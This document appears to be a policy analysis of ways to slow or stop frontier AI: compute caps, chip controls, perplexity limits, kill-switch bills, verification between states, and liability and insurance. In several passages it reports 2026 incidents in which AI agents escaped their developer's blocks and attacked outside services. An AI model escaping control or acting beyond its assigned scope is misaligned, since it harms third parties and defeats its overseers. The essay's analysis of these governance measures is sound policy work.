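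Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25, but well below the 10^26 in SB 53, the RAISE Act and two of the federal bills.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards N. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold.

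Crossing a compute threshold creates duties, such as reporting incidents, but does not make the training unlawful. In the EU, a developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can avoid the strictest duties by persuading the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. Legislators could turn these thresholds into caps, but they chose the numbers for a different purpose. A cap of 10^25 would prohibit training a model with as much compute as Llama 3.1, which was released in 2024.

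### What would enforce a cap?

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers often achieve around 40% of that in training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations occupies about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draws some 40 megawatts. Few companies have that much hardware, so officials could enforce a high cap by tracking chips and data centers.

| Tool | US legal basis today | Pending proposals | Main gap |
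|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | AI OVERWATCH Act, MATCH Act | Chips already in the United States |
| Reporting by data centres | No general duty | 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers | American customers |
| Location checks on chips | No general duty | Chip Security Act | What the chips compute |
| Inspection | Case by case, for instance with a warrant | Kill Switch Act, to verify a shutdown order | Sites that nobody has declared |

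The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited most countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. That limit was close to a cap on each country's computing power. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

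Export controls determine who can buy chips, so they do little to limit an American developer that already has enough of them. The November 2026 rule on remote access has the same limitation. Its threshold of roughly 760 H100s corresponds to about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, which would be a fairly strict limit if it applied to American developers.

Congress is considering three bills on chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, the MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt US controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. All three were pending when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed them on 30 November. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, links them to the annual defence bill, which Congress often uses to pass other measures.

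A location check uses the time a signal takes to travel to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. This could confirm that a chip sold to Singapore has not ended up in Beijing. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is farther away, because network congestion also causes delays.

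Reporting would be more useful for a domestic cap. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and about very large computing clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make these reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order before the proposal became a rule. In the EU, data centres above 500 kilowatts have to report their energy use. These reports could help officials find large sites, but would not show which ones train models.

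### How soon would better algorithms overtake a cap?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose the most capable model took F operations to train, and a government caps new runs at a tenth of that. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years the same capability takes F / g^t operations. It fits under the cap when g^t = 10, so

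t = ln 10 / ln g

The government would have to lower the cap by a factor of g every year to keep developers from matching the old model. The table shows what a cap of 10^26 would fall to after two years of such cuts, and how many H100s could reach the new limit in 100 days.

| g | Time until a cap at a tenth of the frontier is overtaken | 10^26 cap after two years of cuts | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days |
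|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 |

The estimate of 3 comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. The uncertainty range was five to 14 months, or g between 5.3 and 1.8. A 2025 Epoch study that compared models across many benchmarks put g closer to 6. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, argued in late 2025 that g might be about 60 for catching up with a capability another model already has.

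Scher's figure is the outlier, but developers under a cap would be doing this kind of catching up. They would know the capability is possible, and could learn from published methods or train on the existing model's outputs.

Recent data also suggest that the older estimates may be too low. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining but before any further training. Since early 2026 the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs would also reduce the error, so the data don't yield a new value for g.

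A cap on training compute might slow algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique saves about 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

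Developers who can't train above the cap would never benefit from the larger gains. But Davidson guesses the effect on measured progress is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time.

Lowering the cap each year might answer the objection for several years at g = 3. At g = 60 it would fail almost at once, because after two years officials would have to look for single servers with eight chips. The cap would therefore need to be combined with capability tests. A developer would have to restrict any model that exceeded a danger threshold in those tests, even if it was trained below the cap.

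Ending a cap could also cause a sudden jump in capabilities. After two years at g = 3, developers would have methods nine times as efficient, which they could apply to much larger training runs as soon as the cap ended. Lifting the cap in steps would make the increase more gradual.

### Compute spent after pre-training

The formula covers pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, but developers are spending a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that most of OpenAI's gains from 2023 to 2025 came after pre-training. A cap on pre-training alone would not have covered them.

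A law can count the compute used for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does, but inspectors would find reinforcement learning harder to recognise. Much of it involves running the model on practice tasks, which produces chip activity that looks like serving customers. Inspectors would have to check whether the outputs were later used for training.

A training cap does not cover inference in ordinary use. A finished model often does better on hard problems if it can reason for longer, and its owner can run thousands of copies. Generating a token takes about two operations per model parameter. If 1,200 agents, as many as in the July incident, each wrote ten million tokens on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they would use about 10^22 operations, less than 0.03% of the compute used to train the model.

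### The company proposals of November 2026

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting models by their perplexity after training instead of by the compute used to train them. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out his argument. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. OpenAI publishes its logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct token a typical probability of 40%, and the later model 47%.

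Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He did not specify the first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

A perplexity limit avoids the problem with g, because a more efficient run reaches the limit with less compute and must still stop there. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks it is directionally much better than a limit on compute alone. The limit would also take effect soon. On the trend Cotra and Denain describe, log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, so going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year,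 it would have taken nearly three years.

Perplexity also has weaknesses, several of which Pachocki admits. Developers test their models on different data, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own curve, and made a similar point about reinforcement learning, whose effects perplexity does not capture.

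Companies could also game a limit on perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would spot this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also think that existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay gains time.

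On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended the idea to superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable such systems become relative to people. The limits would rise as safeguards improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The essay doesn't specify who would check or what would happen to a company that exceeded a limit, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

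Amodei published his proposal the same day, and he wants limits in law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down. He prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he gives no values for the thresholds. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to build its successor.

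Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait and has postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. The blog accepts that some delay happened because Anthropic also mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Governments could create the same risk by requiring companies to declare training runs in documents for which executives are liable.

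A law could adapt these proposals to respond to a particular incident, though none of them does so now. After a serious escape, for example, the developer might have to keep its new models at the current capability level until outside testers confirmed that its monitoring worked. The limit would not apply to other companies unless their models had the same fault.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes instead limiting the share of compute a company spends on making models more capable. The company would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one hypothetical example, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The limit would also restrict the experiments researchers use to discover better algorithms, so it could lower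 g. The proposal's weakness is that a company could switch the chips back to capabilities research as soon as the limit ended.

### Could governments agree on a cap?

If only one country caps training, developers elsewhere can overtake its companies, so supporters of strict caps usually want an international agreement. MIRI's technical governance team published a draft agreement in November 2025 in which the United States and China would lead a coalition. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent would have to move them to a monitored site.

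These numbers are low because the team expects algorithms to improve. Sixteen H100s could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, so a hidden cluster of that size would need five years to reach the limit. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because hidden clusters would otherwise become more dangerous every year. This would keep it effective for longer than a cap on compute alone, but states would have to monitor researchers as well as machines, and new ideas are much harder to detect than data centres.

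Governments have agreed to far less. After the Chinese president's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced an AI incident channel with China and a continuing dialogue. One government could use the channel to warn the other about an escaped agent, but it does not limit either country's compute. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. China has less reason to admit inspectors while the United States is trying to hold it back, but American negotiators could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.

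*AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios column, reports that employees of AI companies have called for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. It also reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact requiring that humans always control AI. Governments could easily accept that principle, but they would still have to agree on a compute limit and a way to check it.

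### How could one state check another?

A state that stops training will want proof that its rivals have stopped too. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could begin with production and sales records and ask each government to account for the chips it received, though this count would miss smuggled chips. Satellite images and electricity data could reveal a 40-megawatt site, but a cluster of 800 H100s draws only about one megawatt, no more than some ordinary commercial buildings use.

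Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips compute. One method is to have developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, together with the data used in between. Inspectors pick an interval at random and repeat that part of the training on their own machines. If the result matches the saved copy, the developer probably trained the model as declared. To rule out a secret second run, inspectors must account for the remaining time on every chip.

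Dean and Larsen argue that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% of a company's compute, even if the company tried to cheat. For a company with 500,000 H100s, 6% is 30,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. Such an audit could show that the company had moved most of its compute to other work, but not that it had obeyed a cap of 10^26 operations.

Secrecy makes a cap harder to verify. Anthropic invited METR to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but still removed most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to protect information that could accelerate other developers. A government would be even more reluctant to show such material to a rival state. Inspectors might therefore have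 to work inside the data centre, on equipment that both sides have examined, and report only whether a training run exceeded the limit.

Employees could expose some secret training runs that other checks miss. A run of 10^26 operations needs engineers, and any of them might report it if the agreement protected them and gave them a safe place to go. This would work better in a country where staff can already publish open letters than in one where reporting to foreign inspectors could count as espionage.

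## What are the arguments for and against these interventions?

Supporters of a power to stop AI models mainly argue that some harms cannot be undone, that competing developers may stop too late, that an incident reveals faults nobody understands yet, and that only a government can make all companies stop together. The first three arguments support a ban on one company's model after an incident, while the last supports limits on the whole industry, such as a compute cap.

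### Harm that cannot be undone

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed a government power to block dangerous models. He adds that AI may later resemble nuclear material, a threat to humanity as a whole, and would then need stricter rules. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the Kill Switch Act, also mentions human extinction in a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

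The incidents of 2026 caused no harm on that scale. Hugging Face could revoke its stolen credentials, and RubyGems could reopen its sign-ups. The claim therefore depends on a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as the one in July, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation, so the timing and damage figures are only informed guesses. But the July agents already had administrator access, and better hacking skills would have given them more.

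The risk of irreversible harm is a better argument for a short suspension than for a long ban, because a long ban is also hard to undo once customers have left.

### Would companies stop in time?

Amodei also warns of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. In this version, with invented payoffs, two companies each decide whether to pause. Each cell shows company A's payoff first, then company B's.

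| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A continues | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

Company A gains by continuing whatever company B does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if B pauses, and 3 instead of 0 if B continues. B has the same incentive, so both continue and get 3, although both would prefer to pause and get 6. If the government imposes a 5-point fine on any company that continues, A gets 5 by continuing and 6 by pausing if B pauses, and −2 by continuing and 0 by pausing if B continues. The same is true for B, so both companies now do better by pausing.

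Events in 2026 fit this model only partly. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests within about two days in early July, as the model predicts. But OpenAI and Anthropic later halted some of their work for days or weeks without waiting for competitors. A short pause after an embarrassing incident probably harms a company little, and carrying on could damage customers' trust. The dilemma is more relevant to long pauses, because they could make a company lose its place in the market.

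It also answers a common complaint about AI companies that ask for regulation. When AI company employees asked Washington in July to help slow AI down, critics replied that the industry could in theory stop by itself, according to The AI Daily Brief. In the table, a company that sincerely prefers a joint pause still loses by pausing alone.

### Faults that nobody understands yet

Lieu argues that people must be able to turn off a model that goes rogue or has "capabilities you did not expect", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is less alarmed. He says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the system in the July attack did what it was told to do and found security flaws along the way.

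OpenAI had told the agents to exploit software, as Thierer says, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They did so days after OpenAI thought it had blocked their way out. This is good evidence for stopping first and investigating afterwards.

Anthropic's three breaches support the claim less well because they began with misconfigured tests. Suspending those tests dealt with the immediate danger, and banning customers from using the same models would have added little. An unexplained fault justifies stopping the activity where it appeared. Officials should also stop other uses if investigators can't rule out the same fault there.

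### Stopping together

Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Amodei, who signed it, writes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their output. If three developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, a customer could accuse them of forming a cartel. A government order requiring all three to delay would largely remove that risk.

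The Kill Switch Act would not do this, because it targets systems that have already caused an incident. Its main sponsor, Lieu, rejected a general slowdown in October and supported a kill switch, as did Republican Representative Brett Guthrie.

Public opinion may follow a similar pattern. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters wanted developers to have a guaranteed way to shut down their systems, while Frazier reports that about half of US adults want AI development paused. The polls asked different questions, and the institute campaigns on AI risk, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Public support for either measure is also not evidence that it would work.

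### Models beyond the government's reach

Some objections apply to any ban, however well officials carry it out. A US order can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it has little force against a company in China. Thierer raises the objection about foreign systems. Maldonado adds that officials have to evaluate open-weight models before publication, and that foreign models may require sanctions.

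How much a ban reduces misuse depends on how soon another model has the same capabilities. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it put the average gap between Chinese and US models since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared three months into a one-year ban, the ban would keep the capability from attackers for only a quarter of the year. If it appeared after seven months, the ban would do so for a little over half.

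Both figures are averages across many benchmarks, and a particular skill can spread sooner. The security executives who opposed the June order said a Chinese model, Kimi 2.7, could already do what had alarmed officials about Fable 5, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

The availability of substitute models matters less after a loss of control, when the aim is to stop a particular agent. But customers who lose access may switch, and Maldonado warns of pushing them towards models that no US authority can patch, monitor or switch off. If they run agents on such models, there may be no developer who can cut off the next runaway agent. Officials can reduce this risk by leaving the developer's older models available, as the June order did.

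A sponsored post on the website of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, compares the June order to US export controls on encryption in the 1990s. Those controls became hard to sustain because researchers published their methods and competitors rebuilt the products. The comparison fits open-weight models well, but it fits the training of new frontier models less well because training also takes tens of thousands of chips, whereas a mathematician could write encryption software on a laptop.

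### Would a ban help China?

Guthrie said in October, "China's not going to stop." Thierer argues that strict rules could put American developers at a disadvantage. He cites drones as an example, saying that the United States required years of approvals while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market.

This argument is much stronger against an industry-wide halt than against a ban on one model. If all US progress stopped for a month while Chinese developers worked at their usual speed, a seven-month US lead would shrink by about a month. A 30-day ban on one model would shrink it far less, because other American companies would continue. A one-year halt to all US training could eliminate the lead, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had fewer new American models to learn from. Thierer's drone example also concerns approval before use, which can delay every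 product, whereas an incident ban affects only the system involved in the incident.

A sudden ban can also drive foreign customers away from American companies. Maldonado calls American AI a "revocable dependency" and thinks the June order helped Chinese open-weight developers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who wrote that a nation dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight". The essay also reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, complained that the government was loosening chip controls for China while cutting allies off from Anthropic's models.

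Nobody has yet measured how many customers left because of the order. Much of the alarm arose because it singled out foreigners, including allies, and came without warning. An order after a loss of control could apply to Americans and foreigners alike and state when access would return. That would reassure allies somewhat, but a careful foreign buyer would still want a second supplier.

### Defenders and customers

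Security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, argued in an open letter that the June order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Stamos said that Fable 5 could write code demonstrating a software flaw, which also helps engineers fix it, but that only Anthropic's Mythos models could turn such code into fully automated attacks. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not".

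Some of the executives who signed the letter had warned about the dangers of Mythos in April, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Stamos's distinction makes their warning compatible with calling for the release of Fable 5, but it helps less with Mythos 5, which they also asked the government to release.

Banning a model could deprive defenders of a good tool when they need it most, during an attack by runaway agents. But relying on the same model that is attacking them would be risky, and they could use other companies' models instead. That alternative fails if several companies' models have the same fault, so officials considering an industry-wide stop should keep some tested models available to hospitals, power companies and others who have to defend themselves.

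The evidence of customers' losses in June is thin. IsDown's *AI Gateway* (2026) records an outage of about 49 hours at Netlify, a web-hosting company whose customers could reach Fable 5 through its service, and rates it as minor. The 49 hours can't be the full interruption, because Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July. Legion LegalTech called its harm "existential" but dropped its suit before it had to prove this. CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a warning about possible effects on hospitals, energy providers and banks. None of these accounts estimates total losses.

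Banning an established model would probably cause more disruption than the June ban on Fable 5, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Small companies may suffer most. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that they are more likely than large ones to depend on a single frontier model.

Customers can protect themselves by arranging a second supplier, though Maldonado regards that expense as a tax on productivity. Some of this spending is worthwhile anyway, because cloud services and models also fail for ordinary reasons. When there is time to give it, advance notice would reduce the remaining cost, since a company with one day's warning can at least move its most urgent work.

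### Catching up after a pause

A suspended developer can keep collecting ideas, data and chips, and then move faster once the suspension ends. If a pause lasts T months and progress afterwards runs at k times its normal speed, the developer is back on its old path after

T / (k − 1)

months. After a six-month pause, a developer that worked twice as fast as before would catch up in six months. At one and a half times its normal speed, it would take a year.

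Catching up would remove the delay and could make the following months more dangerous, because testers would have less time to examine each new model. Amodei replies that the time gained is valuable if researchers use it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks, but that researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

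A pause in biology research is a modest precedent for these interventions. In 1974, scientists agreed to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and a conference at Asilomar in California set safety rules the following year. Research then expanded quickly under those rules. The field was much smaller than today's AI industry and had far less money at stake, so the case shows only that a pause can lead to better safeguards.

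A short ban on one model delays little progress, so there is little catching up to do when it ends. For a longer halt, the government should require specific safety work in the meantime and lift the restrictions in steps.

### Would companies do only the minimum?

Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and no longer compete to do better. Amodei partly shares this concern. In a note to his June essay, he writes that a rigid list of requirements could lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on rules that matter very little, while the list leaves out some of the biggest risks. The 95% figure appears to be illustrative, but he says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary policy.

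This is a good objection to long checklists, but a weaker one to a duty to be able to stop every copy of a model within, say, an hour and to have an outside expert check that the switch works. Competition has not reliably produced even that minimum, since OpenAI found a forgotten version of its July model only on 29 July.

Some supporters expect companies to do more than the legal minimum for commercial reasons. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the Kill Switch Act, argues that developers with good control systems will win customers that their competitors can't. Liability can add another incentive, because in US negligence cases a company that obeyed a regulation can usually still lose if a careful company would have done more. Congress could state in the Act that this rule still applies.

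### Could officials punish a company they dislike?

Better procedures can make political abuse harder, though they can't recall a downloaded model. Thierer calls a government kill switch "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". *Reason* reports that Congress dropped a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly because of similar fears about free speech.

People who want stricter AI rules share this fear. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports the Kill Switch Act but objected to the June order, saying such decisions shouldn't be impulsive or subject to "political favoritism", according to an AFP report in Japan Today. AFP notes that the Trump administration had already ended all its contracts with Anthropic. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests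 undermines trust in its oversight of AI.

None of this proves that officials acted out of hostility, and Commerce said it had evaluated the risks itself. But Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether he would have treated another company the same way. A Secretary with discretion to order a shutdown can also show favouritism by leaving a friendly company alone after a worse incident.

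Amodei would limit the power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and add protections against arbitrary decisions. The security executives asked for public rule-making and time for companies to fix problems, according to Defense One (2026). Support for making the rules public is also broad. The R Street Institute, which employs Thierer, and the consumer group Public Citizen both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

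California's administration made a more detailed proposal in November. State officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works, withdraw the order once the danger has passed and investigate every case afterwards. The legislature would have to approve the proposal before the state could use these powers.

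These protections would help a company that officials had treated unfairly, but not one harmed when officials spared its competitor. So a law could also require officials to publish a short report whenever they consider an order and decide against it. Courts and journalists could then compare how officials treat different companies.

Companies can also try to use safety rules against their competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of this and quotes a critic who summarizes his position as "ban my competition". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These thresholds exempt start-ups but could still burden a large open-weight developer, which can't withdraw its models after release. The accusation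 applies more to required pre-release tests than to incident bans, which affect whichever company's system misbehaved.

### Would companies stop reporting incidents?

Aviation offers some evidence for Maldonado's warning that shutdowns make companies less candid. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. If they report within ten days, the FAA generally doesn't fine them or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation. The protection excludes crimes and accidents.

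Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers who reported mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. But the law also made failing to report punishable, so the increase can't be attributed to the protection alone.

People may fail to report incidents because they don't realize they have to, as well as because they fear punishment. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals' reporting systems had recorded only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. The most common reason events went unreported was that staff didn't think they had to report them. AI companies would probably make the same mistake if "incident" were defined vaguely.

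A pilot risks a licence, while an AI developer could lose a fortune. Suppose that reporting an incident gives a developer a 30% chance of a ban that would cost it $1 billion, an expected cost of $300 million. If it hides the incident, there is a 25% chance that outsiders find out, and it then faces the same risk of a ban plus a fine F. The expected cost of hiding is

0.25 × ($300 million + F)

so the developer saves money by hiding the incident unless the fine exceeds $900 million. If the chance of discovery rises to 75%, a fine of just over $100 million is enough. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference in either case. Anthropic proposes fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, which could be large enough, but better detection would achieve more than most fines.

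The events of 2026 suggest that the threat of a ban is only part of the reason companies don't report incidents. OpenAI kept quiet about the RubyGems and German wiki incidents although no US law let officials ban its models over them. Anthropic disclosed its breaches in July, only weeks after the government had taken two of its models offline. OpenAI's disclosure may have made it easier for Anthropic to come forward, so this one case can't show that bans have no effect on reporting.

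A law could protect companies from fines if they report incidents promptly, but it couldn't also promise never to stop the system, because the report may be the first sign that the system is dangerous. California's proposal relies on tighter deadlines instead. It would cut the limit for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Shorter deadlines help only if the company admits that an incident has happened, so they need to be backed by auditors or protected whistleblowers.

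### What are the alternatives?

Liability, audits, staged access and insurance could make incidents rarer, but they are much less useful for stopping a system that is already out of control.

| Tool | When it takes effect | Who decides | Can it stop a running system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | After a trigger | Officials | Yes, if the developer controls every copy |
| Liability | After harm, often years later | A court | Rarely, through an injunction |
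| Mandatory audit | Before and during use | An outside auditor | No, unless the law attaches a stop to the findings |
| Staged access | Before wide release | The developer, or officials who set conditions | Partly, by withdrawing access from some users |
| Insurance | When cover starts or is renewed | An insurer | Only if cover is compulsory and the insurer withdraws it |

**Liability** makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, so officials don't have to predict anything. It suits incidents like the July attack, because OpenAI could easily pay an $18 million clean-up bill. It works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the developer would expect to pay at most $500 million, so liability gives it far too little reason to prevent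 the disaster.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial solution in 2024, in which courts would award extra damages in smaller cases if the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe. If a break-in had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the developer would pay another $100 million. But a jury would have to estimate that chance, which officials also struggle to do.

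**Mandatory audits** can find faults before anyone gets hurt. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Evaluators with this access could tell officials within hours which models were running, which would make short, narrow bans easier. But evaluators may be reluctant to criticise a company that chose them. A public authority could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers.

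**Staged access** applies the same gradual steps as lifting a suspension, but starts at a model's first release. It disadvantages those who have to wait, such as small security companies that aren't on the approved list. To prevent loss of control, the stages would have to begin inside the developer, because the July agents escaped before their main model had any customers. The company could first run a new model without internet access or the ability to start other agents, then add one permission at a time.

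**Insurance** gives private insurers a reason to check a developer's precautions. US nuclear reactor owners must buy $500 million of private cover for each site, and they share larger losses through an industry pool, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool could give AI developers a reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents.

Insurers have little history to help them price the risk of a runaway agent, and one fault could produce thousands of claims on the same day. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers wanted to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. If the law made cover compulsory and no insurer would sell it, the developer would have to stop. This would effectively be a ban, but the developer would have no right to a hearing or an appeal.
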